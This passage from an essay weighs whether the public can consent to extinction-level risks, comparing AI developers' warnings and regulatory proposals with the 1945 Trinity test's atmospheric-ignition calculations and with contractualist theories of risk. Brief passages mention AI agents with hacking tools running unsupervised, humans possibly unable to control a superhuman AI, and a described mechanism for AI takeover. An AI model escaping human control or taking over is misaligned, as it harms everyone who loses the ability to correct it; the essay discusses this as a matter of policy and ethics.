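In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport writes that he does not believe AI agents can become superintelligent on their own, because the language models they rely on are more limited and uneven than companies suggest in their announcements. He explains that an agent is an ordinary program that tells a language model its goal, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, and repeats. He sees the real danger in one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools and few safety checks and runs for days without supervision.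 He thinks the companies could stop developing it at almost no cost to their projected revenue.

Recent progress makes any fixed ceiling on language models' abilities hard to defend, though Newport may be right about their limits. Amodei wrote in June that four years earlier models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

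In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is less interested in the odds than in who sets the terms of the debate. He argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on the public, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and a habit of assuming that the people who make a technology know best. His point about expertise is a good one, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make somebody an authority on human extinction. But the industry did not invent the story by itself. Ball mentions earlier warnings from Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom had an AI product to sell.

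In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Natasha Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that the executives issued their warnings just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Lennard declines to guess whether they are sincere, and argues that either way, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. It may well be convenient, but that isn't evidence about whether the danger exists.

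If the sceptics are right, Ellsberg's objection does not apply to AI, just as it does not apply to Trinity if Bethe was right. But the developers cannot easily use this defence, because many of them say they believe in the danger. A man who fires a gun into a crowd, believing it is loaded, has done something terrible even if it turns out to be empty. Newport condemns the companies on similar grounds. He does not expect them to build a superintelligence, but he is angry that they are trying to build something they think could kill everyone.

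Other objections to the companies remain even if the risk of extinction is zero. Lennard is concerned that very rich executives control a technology that already does harm through data centres and weapons. Ball is concerned that politicians and journalists have few ways to challenge what technologists tell them. Newport wants Congress to consider acting against reckless work on hacking agents. These complaints about private power do not require a special rule about risking everyone's life. People usually survive such harms and can do something about them, which would be impossible after an extinction. A town can turn down a data centre, a school system can ban chatbots, and a court can award damages.

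### Asking for outside control

Amodei's November essay is partly about who should decide. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because even if Anthropic and most of its competitors were perfectly careful, one careless company could put the public at risk. He argued that only a law could bind every company, so he proposed that governments be able to block a dangerous model, including one that a company was still training or using internally.

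This is a substantial concession, because the Race to the Top relies on recruits, customers and publicity to improve other companies' conduct, and Amodei now accepts that those pressures are not enough. He has also appealed to legitimacy, not only safety. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post from five days earlier in which he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for the sake of efficiency or security.

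Amodei distinguishes between whether to build AI and how to build it, and most of his proposals give the public a say in how. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would make that judgment. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replies that "no one voted for this", and that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with Amodei's attempt to replace people with machines. A government with the power to block training could in principle refuse every application, so Amodei's plan does allow for a public no, though he would argue against it.

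Altman and Brockman also concede, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote, that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In that case, good engineering alone would not be enough, and someone would have to decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass people.

Critics on the left doubt that the companies should have much influence over the answer. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but does not want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf especially criticizes the September plan to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to supervisors who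 work inside banks, but Karpf replied that supervisors are there because the government requires it. Without such a requirement, he expects that the evaluators will either be outmatched by the company's staff or apply for jobs at the company. Amodei's November proposal to make this access compulsory answers part of the objection, but not the complaint that the industry is helping to write its own rules.

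Sacks criticizes the plan from the opposite side. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called it obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He reasons that assessments and audits are fixed costs. If they came to ten million dollars a year, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with thirty employees might have to close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

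This is a reasonable worry about badly drafted rules, but it does not show that rules are unnecessary. A law requiring fire doors may still be good even though their manufacturers profit from it, provided somebody else writes the specification. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote in October that some of the ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies". To that extent, his dispute with Amodei is about which companies the rules should cover.

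Sacks asks the executives why they need the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, presents this question as proof that they are bluffing. They can slow down to some extent, since Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January and now waits 14 days before it lets a new model do research on making future models more capable. The executives' usual answer, that rivals would overtake them, explains why they don't do more. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company wants it to. If, as Sacks told CBS News, safety is up to the developers, then a few executives decide how much danger everyone else must live with, including people who have never used their products.

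## Was there any chance to consent to?

Bethe defended the Trinity test by arguing that nobody has to consent to a danger that does not exist. Later research supports him on the physics. It is harder to say how confident anyone could justifiably have been in July 1945, and the best-known figures for the chance of ignition rest on very little evidence.

### Why the air does not burn

The fullest calculation is in the report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller finished in August 1946. They compared how fast fusion heats the air with how fast radiation cools it. If cooling is faster than heating at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the explosion was.

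At temperatures high enough for fusion, electrons separate from their atoms. When a free electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays called bremsstrahlung, or braking radiation. Hot air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and carry energy away. In March 1946 many scientists were asking Bethe why stars could sustain a nuclear reaction if air and water could not. Bethe answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which republished the article in 2020, that the sun stays hot because its radiation cannot easily escape.

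Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse. Konopinski and his colleagues therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure:

- They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse practically every time they touch. In one version of the calculation they applied this even to slow nuclei, whose electric charges normally keep them apart.
- They assumed that every fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), which was the most that any likely reaction could supply as heat.
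- They assumed that this energy stays on the spot and goes first to other nuclei, where it can cause more fusion, before the electrons start to radiate it away.

They then divided the rate at which the air loses energy by the rate at which it gains energy, and called the result the safety factor. Any value above 1 means the reaction dies out. The factor falls as the air gets hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

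A bomb can't get anywhere near the temperature at which the margin is 1.6, so that margin isn't alarming. The temperature, 10 MeV, is more than 100 billion degrees, while Physics Today puts the air around a nuclear explosion at a few million.

The air would also have to be that hot over a large region. The fast helium nuclei that nitrogen fusion produces travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a smaller fireball would lose much of its energy through its edges. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres contains about 775,000 cubic metres of air. Heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from splitting every nucleus in more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium. Trinity released less than a millionth of that energy. The three physicists also thought that at most one per cent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which would make the shortfall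 at least a hundred times greater.

They considered a hydrogen bomb more dangerous because less of its energy turns into radiation. But their summary, reprinted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, gives the size needed to ignite the atmosphere as more than 1,000 cubic metres, about the volume of a large house. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it by Compton scattering, which would cool them further.

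The report concludes that it would be unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread, and even more unreasonable to expect it to spread without limit. It still allows a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. It ends by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable".

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the sea could sustain a spreading fusion reaction under any circumstances. The sea would need twenty times as much deuterium as it contains, and even then igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, about a billion times as powerful as Trinity.

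### What they had worked out before the test

People make opposite mistakes about when the physicists did these calculations. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) dates the publication of Teller and Konopinski's report to about six months before Trinity. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios, in a statement the centre posted, that scientists did the calculations only after the test. He was arguing that people should assess the risks of new technologies, such as AI in missile warning systems, before using them. That is good advice, but the Manhattan Project is a poor example of ignoring it because its physicists did the calculations before the test.

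Bethe made the first calculation in 1942, and theorists at Los Alamos made a more careful one early in the laboratory's history, according to the official history David Hawkins wrote soon after the war. The theorists assumed that only the most energetic reaction took place and that nuclei fused as readily as theory allowed. Even at 3 MeV, the reaction was too weak to sustain itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the temperature at which they expected a hydrogen bomb's fuel to start burning, and further still above the temperature of a fission bomb.

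The method is the same as in the 1946 report, but the margin is wider, at least partly because the assumed temperature is lower. The main argument existed before the test, but it is unclear how much of the later detail, such as the factor of 1.6 or the 57-metre sphere, did too.

In that history, Hawkins wrote that "science and common sense" had assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. He sounded less certain decades later, when he told Ellsberg that nobody had shown the chance to be zero. But he had also left open a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth in the history, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

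Teller's letter to Fermi of October 1945 is harder to reconcile with Bethe's account. Teller argued that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air, and added that the risks had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". He wanted the weapon he favoured to look safe, and calling the earlier one riskier helped. But he had also supervised the work on ignition, and he described the conclusions of July 1945 as less secure than Bethe remembered them. According to Nautilus, Bethe said he had not believed in ignition "from the first minute", so he may have needed less evidence to rule it out.

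Before Trinity, the physicists could call ignition impossible without measurements of nitrogen fusion, because they had replaced the missing measurement with roughly the largest value that the size of the nuclei allows. Similarly, someone who doesn't know how much the passengers in a lift weigh can still work out that it is safe by assuming that every one of them is enormous. Physics Today's view that the physicists needed the measurements is therefore too strict.

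The 1946 report's call for further work came too late to warn anyone about Trinity, but the government did act on it. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the measurements were needed. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The United States kept testing bombs without waiting for these results.

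### Three in a million

The most precise figure for the risk comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She reported that his limit was about three in a million and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", which implies an estimate just below the limit. Later writers changed the number and what it meant.

| Writer | Date | Figure | What it is supposed to be |
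|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Buck | 1959 | About three in a million | Compton's limit, with the calculated chance slightly lower |
| Horace Dudley | 1975 | Slightly less than three in a million | The chance of ignition |
| Horgan | 2015 | Slightly less than one in three million | The chance Compton had calculated |
| Tegmark and his co-authors | 2025 | Less than three in a hundred thousand | The chance Compton and his colleagues had estimated |

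One in three million is nine times smaller than Buck's figure, and looks like a simple slip.

Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Chicago, used the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to argue that ignition was still a danger. Bethe replied in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Today I Found Out also quotes Bethe's denial, in the same reply, that there had ever been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, agreed, citing extremely conservative calculations. Dudley then suggested several other ways a runaway reaction might start, and the magazine's editor closed the discussion.

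In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent doubts that Buck got Compton wrong. He points out that Compton never corrected her, although the article made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. But Kent also finds it hard to see how anyone could have calculated the number. Konopinski and his colleagues compared rates of heating and cooling. They gave no probability and nothing from which anyone could calculate one.

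In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In 1976 he had instead blamed a mistake by Buck. Either way, Bethe did not believe that anyone had calculated it.

Kent is probably right that Compton said something like this. Compton had three years to correct the article before he died, and an experienced writer is unlikely to have invented such a specific number. But the stricter condition in Compton's memoir, published three years before the interview, would not have allowed a three-in-a-million chance. He may have just wanted a number that sounded very small. The figure is some evidence of how much risk Compton thought tolerable, at least in retrospect, but not of the actual risk.

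### Fermi's ten per cent

The other famous figure is much higher. Ellsberg, relying on a single source, reports that Fermi said before the test that "it would be a miracle if the atmosphere were ignited", and then put the chance of a miracle at about ten per cent.

Taken literally, this makes no sense, since something that happens one time in ten is not a miracle. It sounds like a joke, as do Fermi's bets on ignition, because nobody who bet that the world would end could have collected. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe ignition was possible and offered the bets only to relieve the tension.

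Some writers leave out the miracle, which makes Fermi's joke read as a forecast. According to an essay on the website of Salisbury CND (2025), a British peace group, Fermi "privately" put the chance of global ruin at about ten per cent. Matheny's statement, which CSET posted, more carefully attributes the figure to "one account" but also omits the miracle.

Bethe was not a neutral witness, and he was speaking 46 years after the event. Ellsberg, as quoted in Future and Cosmos, writes that when the theorists first discussed ignition, Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that it was impossible. People also joke about things that worry them. So Fermi may have thought the chance was above zero. But he went to watch the test, which makes it very hard to believe that he thought the chance was ten per cent.

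According to Today I Found Out, several soldiers guarding the site were so disturbed by the joke about burning up the world that they asked to leave before the test, which infuriated its director, Kenneth Bainbridge. If the story is true, they come closest in this history to members of the public who heard about the risk and refused it. But they had heard about it from a joke, and leaving New Mexico would not have protected them if the atmosphere had ignited.

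### When the calculation is wrong

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion and lithium-7 to do nothing, but the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. The yield was fifteen megatons, while Ord gives the expected yield as five. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

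Castle Bravo's designers had worked on their problem for much longer than anyone had worked on ignition, and they knew more about fusion by then. Ord argues that people should have demanded a less than one per cent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation before Trinity, and that a mistake like Castle Bravo makes it hard to claim the calculation met this standard.

Ord had earlier worked out the general problem with two colleagues. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the disaster, *A* the statement that the argument is sound, and ¬*A* the statement that it is flawed. The full chance of disaster is

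P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | ¬*A*) × P(¬*A*)

where P(*X* | *A*) means the chance of *X* if *A* is true. The first half of the sum is what the experts calculated. The second half is model error.

Suppose experts put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader thinks disaster is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts the chance in that case at one in a thousand too. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. This makes the total chance of disaster just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. If the experts had said the disaster was impossible, as Bethe did, the total would still be one in a million.

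This is close to Compton's figure only by coincidence, because the thousands are round numbers chosen for illustration. Other choices give very different results.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Risk from model error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |

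Some evidence supports the first column. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong in one or two per cent of cases, although lives depend on it. Physics may well be more reliable than medicine, but retraction rates include only the errors that somebody notices.

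The second column is mostly guesswork, and the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, shows why that matters. Physicists argued that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the stars, so artificial ones would not destroy the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left on a destroyed planet to notice. They repaired the argument and put the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

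*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies similar reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the bigger machine near Geneva. One physicist who worked on its safety gave a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is nearly that reliable, so the figure is much less informative to a judge than it seems.

Ord and colleagues argue that although unknown errors could make the true risk lower as well as higher, a risk of one in a billion can fall very little but rise a great deal. They also answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do it, they argue, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Teller, however, had described a specific way a nuclear explosion might ignite the air,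 and nobody had described a way that leaving the bomb on its tower might do so.

They divide errors into three kinds, which helps in judging the ignition argument. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The arithmetic may be wrong, or the model may leave something out, as it did at Castle Bravo.

For ignition, a mistake in the theory was unlikely, since the forces between nuclei and the behaviour of radiation were among the better understood parts of physics. Several able people had also checked the arithmetic. The most serious worry was that the calculation had left something out. Pessimistic assumptions protect a calculation against wrong values for what it includes, but not against anything it leaves out. Konopinski and his colleagues admitted this when they mentioned some "less simple" kind of burning.

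Physics Today notes that they did not consider how neutrons from the bomb would turn atmospheric nitrogen, the gas they were studying, into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction could not have ignited anything, but by the 1960s nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

In March 1946, when the United States was preparing to explode a bomb under water, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, wrote to Bethe that he knew little about nuclear physics, but that "even the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what might happen so far into new territory. He thought an outsider would find the case for running even the slightest risk very weak, and he feared the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the argument was.

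The betting on the size of the Trinity explosion gives his worry some support. Today I Found Out lists guesses from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Bethe, who led the theorists, guessed 8,000, less than half the true figure. An outsider might reasonably ask why Bethe was so certain that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere if he could be that wrong about the size of the explosion.

The best answer is that the two predictions needed very different accuracy. The yield depended on untested engineering, and an error of a factor of two was enough to lose the bet. For ignition, Bethe could have been wrong about the yield by a factor of a thousand without any danger. The argument against ignition also rested on three points. The bomb was too cool, it could heat too little air, and the air would lose heat faster than fusion supplied it. A mistake about how readily nitrogen fuses would not have affected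 the first two. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with partly independent arguments like these, because they are less likely to fail together.

Bethe was therefore right that ignition was impossible, and he had excellent reasons for thinking so before the test, but that did not entitle him to treat the chance of a mistake as zero. An outsider in July 1945 who had not seen the proof would sensibly have put the chance of ignition very low but above zero, and nobody could have said precisely how low. There was a risk to consent to, although it lay almost entirely in the possibility that a few good physicists had overlooked something.

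### AI has no such calculation

Nobody has produced a similar argument for AI, in either direction. The physicists could assume the worst about nitrogen because a nucleus has a definite size, which limits how often it can collide with another. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a trained model might do or what goals it might acquire, so a developer cannot assume the worst and still show that everyone would survive.

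*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that probabilities of an AI catastrophe are worthless because they aren't based on large trials. It compares AI developers with NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use rough and disputed expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice.

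Model error also has a different effect when the estimated risk is high. In the formula, adding one in a hundred thousand can double a risk of one in a hundred thousand, but it makes no practical difference to a risk of ten per cent. A guess of ten per cent could also be much too high, whereas a calculation of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. Ellsberg's supporters argue against Bethe that experts overlook things, but this is therefore no reason to raise the developers' own estimates, and sceptics can use it to lower them.

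The lack of a calculation doesn't help either side much on the size of the risk, but it helps the critics on consent. Bethe's defence needs a positive reason to believe that the danger is negligible, and he had one that any trained physicist could have checked if the government had allowed it. A developer who says only that nobody can know the odds has not given such a reason.

Critics have described a mechanism for an AI takeover, and many people who build the systems find it credible. A sceptic can still answer that a takeover is like the pencil, a disaster with no plausible mechanism, which nobody needs to disprove. Gary Marcus comes close to this when he says he knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. But most of Teller's colleagues also doubted him from the start in 1942, and they still did the calculation.

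## Can everyone on Earth consent to a risk?

An outsider in July 1945 had reason to think the chance of ignition was very low but above zero, so people had a risk to accept or refuse. Ellsberg complained that nobody asked them. But physicists who wanted to ask would have needed a way to turn 2.3 billion answers into one decision, and it is not obvious that any such method would count as consent.

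### One refusal stops everything

A patient may refuse an operation that every doctor in the hospital recommends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this with politics, where a common defence of democracy is that many voters judging together are likely to be right. A patient is one person who usually knows less than the doctors, but she still has a veto. The operation is on her own body, and her refusal doesn't prevent other patients from having theirs.

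Nobody can refuse atmospheric ignition in that way, because the air over one country cannot burn without the air over the next. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to describe the dilemma. If everyone affected has a veto, one refusal stops a project, and large engineering projects would practically end. Without a veto, some people bear a risk they never accepted. Hansson thinks the second arrangement should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

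A universal veto does not test whether a project is a good one, even if a project that might kill everyone ought to be easy to stop. If only one person in a hundred million would refuse anything, out of spite, confusion or religious conviction, then 23 of the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 would have refused any project before hearing what it was.

A veto can also let one person doom everyone else. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a mission to deflect it has a tiny chance of making things worse. A single refusal would stop the mission. Pacaol and Tumulak (2026), in *Earned Consent*, make a related argument about solar geoengineering, or cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Critics say that nobody may do this without the consent of states and their citizens. Pacaol and Tumulak answer that other considerations can override the need for consent. This seems right when everyone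 is already in danger, but it would have done little to justify the Manhattan Project's risk in July 1945, when waiting did not risk human extinction.

Geoengineering is probably the closest parallel in the philosophical literature, because it affects the whole world for a long time and people cannot escape it. The Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for geoengineering research, ask researchers to consult the people affected and "ideally" to obtain their prior informed consent. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* explains why researchers would rarely obtain it. They could not reach everybody, and people not yet born cannot consent. They could not properly inform people about effects that scientists do not understand. Agreement is also hardly voluntary if people who refuse face the same effects as people who accept.

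Even a perfect system of consent forms would come late in the process. A rancher in New Mexico could have used his form to accept or refuse the test, but not to propose waiting a year or bringing in Swiss physicists to check the calculation.

### Paying instead of asking

If nobody can ask everyone on Earth for consent, compensating them might be enough. Robert Nozick considered compensation as a substitute for consent in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of strong individual rights. He asked why a society should forbid acts that violate people's rights when it could allow them on condition that the offender fully compensates the victim. One of his answers was that people would dread having their arms broken even if they were certain of a generous payment afterwards. Another was that someone who takes first and pays later sets the terms alone, when the owner might have bargained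 for a share of the profit. But Nozick could not forbid every act that might violate someone's rights, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at slight risk.

His point about fear does not fit the ignition case well, because the public had never heard of the Trinity test and so was not afraid of it. If fear were the only objection to imposing a risk, the best way to treat the people exposed would be to hide it from them. His point about bargaining fits better, since the American government decided by itself what the test was worth and how much risk everyone else should bear for it.

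Compensation after an extinction would be impossible, because there would be no victims or heirs left to receive the money, nobody to pay it and no court to order the payment. Any compensation would have to come beforehand, for being exposed to the risk.

Paying everyone to accept a small risk is at least affordable. If each person accepted ten dollars to bear a one-in-a-million chance of death, that would value a life at ten million dollars, roughly the figure American government agencies use. Paying all eight billion people would cost 80 billion dollars. At the same rate, paying them to accept a ten per cent risk, which is Evan Hubinger's estimate, would cost a million dollars each, or 8,000 trillion dollars in total. That is about seventy times the world's annual output, and people would surely want a higher rate for a larger risk.

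Even the ten dollars would be a forced sale, because nobody could send the money back and stay safe.

### What people would agree to

Wong examines two substitutes for actual consent. One is implied consent, in which officials infer agreement from what people already do. They reason that if millions of people drive, they must accept that level of danger and cannot complain about another technology that is no more dangerous. This assumes that people want the same things in different parts of their lives and that their values don't change. It also gives a great deal of power to whoever measures the risks, since that person can announce what everyone else has agreed to.

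The risks people take with their own lives are particularly weak evidence that they would consent to a risk of extinction. A man who smokes and rides a motorcycle accepts a fair chance of dying early, but that doesn't show he would accept the same chance of his daughters dying with him, along with everybody they know.

The other substitute is hypothetical consent, the claim that people would agree to something if they were asked and reasoned well. It is the easiest kind of consent to obtain because nobody has to be asked, but it is also the easiest to doubt. Someone might have sold their bicycle for a fair price if asked, but that does not entitle anyone to take it and leave the money. Wong also argues that if the reasons for a decision are good enough that any sensible person would accept them, those reasons justify the decision and the imaginary agreement adds nothing.

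Sensible people also disagree about what is worth risking. Compton knew as much about the ignition question as almost anyone, and according to his memoir he would have refused any chance of ending mankind, even to escape Nazi rule. Anyone who defends the test by saying that informed people would have agreed to a small risk has to explain why Compton's refusal does not count.

### Justifying a risk to each person

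In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tried to keep the appeal of hypothetical agreement without claiming that anyone had actually agreed. He argued, roughly, that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. This is a form of contractualism, the view that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. People object on their own behalf, and objections from different people are not added together. If one person will die unless a billion others put up with a headache, the headaches do not outweigh the death, because no single headache is as bad as dying.

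This gives each person a kind of veto, but only when their objection is stronger than other people's objections to the alternative.

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's objection to an act that might hurt them. Frick (2015) defends the ex ante version in *Contractualism and social risk*. This version bases the objection on the person's prospects before the act, so a one-in-a-million chance of death gives them only a very small objection. Scanlon's original version was ex post, which bases the objection on what the person ends up suffering. As Zameska explains it, the full outcome counts, however unlikely it was.

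Suppose a vaccine will spare a million children a week of fever but kill one of them, and nobody can tell which. In the ex ante version this may well be acceptable, since each child takes a tiny risk of death to avoid a week of fever. In the ex post version it is not, because one child will die, while none of the others would have suffered more than a week of fever without the vaccine.

Ex post contractualism seems to forbid too much, because roads, factories and hospitals all eventually kill someone. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which refuse to add up harms work only in "a handful of oddball cases", and would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary risks. Ex ante contractualism permits too much. If a blood test revealed which child would die, nobody would allow the vaccine, although the only change is that the victim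 is now known. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that this kind of information should not matter so much. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante version cannot explain why society owes reasonable compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices.

Fried's objection to contractualism is less damaging for atmospheric ignition than for traffic, because a rule that covers only risks of killing everyone would not restrict driving, surgery or vaccines. Even if contractualism works only for unusual cases at the margins of social life, it would still apply to the Trinity test.

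### Two ways to risk 2.3 billion lives

Suppose an experiment gives each of 2.3 billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. It might release a chemical that is fatal to the rare person with an unlucky reaction. A second experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 2.3 billion together and otherwise harms nobody. For either one,

expected deaths = 2,300,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2,300.

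| | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| What will almost certainly happen | Between 2,150 and 2,450 people die | Nobody dies |
| Chance that nobody dies | About 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹ | 999,999 in a million |
| What happens if things go badly | A few hundred more deaths than expected | Everyone dies |

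Ex ante contractualists have little reason to distinguish the two experiments, because each person's prospects are the same in both. They care about what each person stands to gain. An American soldier who expected to land on a Japanese beach that autumn might gladly have accepted a one-in-a-million risk to end the war sooner. A farmer in neutral Sweden would have gained little from the test, so she could reasonably have rejected it at almost any odds. This objection is close to Ellsberg's, and it applies even if the chance of ignition was small.

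A defender could answer that contractualists judge general principles rather than single acts, and that over a lifetime the farmer benefits from other people's freedom to take small risks. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, report a similar suggestion from Hansson. He would allow people to expose someone to a risk only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving fits this fairly well, since pedestrians also ride in ambulances and eat food that arrives by lorry. It is hard to name a system of risking everyone's life that benefited a Swedish farmer in 1945. AI developers could more plausibly say that a farmer today would share in the cures they hope for.

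Ex post contractualism gives a stranger result. About 2,300 people will die in the first experiment, and each of them has the strongest possible complaint. The experiment would be acceptable only if stopping it would harm other people just as seriously, as it might in the middle of a world war. The verdict on the second experiment depends on how ex post contractualists treat an outcome that will probably never happen. If they give it full weight, as Zameska describes, everyone may object as though they were certain to die, but the same reasoning would forbid almost anything that could conceivably kill someone. If they consider only people who will in fact be harmed, there will almost certainly be none, so the objection is very weak. On that view, risking everyone's life would be easier to justify than a chemical release that kills 2,300 people.

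That is very hard to believe. It follows because contractualists compare one person's loss with another's without counting how many people share it, so 2.3 billion deaths count no more than one.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, an article on how to weigh objections, distinguishes two kinds of risk that both versions treat as one. A rolled die has a real chance of landing on six. A sealed envelope already contains a particular letter, so "one in a million" describes only what an observer knows about it. The article proposes that only the first kind of risk should make an objection smaller. Ignition was like the envelope, because the air either could sustain the reaction or could not. It could not, so nobody really had a complaint. But a physicist who was still unsure in June 1945 could not have treated everyone's objection as a millionth as strong because of his own doubt. He would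 have had to admit that he did not know whether they had no objection or the strongest one possible.

Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under. That would explain how the farmer could have a complaint even if nothing happens to her. Scharding (2021), in *Contractualism and risk preferences*, points out that people also differ in how much risk they like to take, so some could reasonably reject a limit that suits everyone else. She argues for taking individual preferences into account. This is possible for many dangers, since a cautious person can stay off motorcycles, but everyone has to live with the same global risk, however cautious they are.

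Expected deaths are also a poor guide here because the first experiment leaves nearly everyone alive to punish those responsible and prevent it from happening again. The second could also prevent future generations from being born. Häggström uses Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them means ten billion expected lives lost, over four million times as many as the 2,300.

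People disagree about whether those lives belong in the sum. Häggström thinks there is a good case for including them, but he finds the argument an impractical detour when people alive today are in danger. He also warns that philosophers have never agreed on whether it makes sense to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Contractualists have a different difficulty, because someone who is never born cannot object to anything, so the end of all future generations does not count as anyone's complaint.

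### Who should have a say

Democratic theorists have a simpler principle than Scanlon's. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) formulates it as the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. According to Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, it appeals because people who have no say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. If a town votes to build an incinerator on its boundary, families on the other side will breathe the smoke, and it seems unfair that they have no vote.

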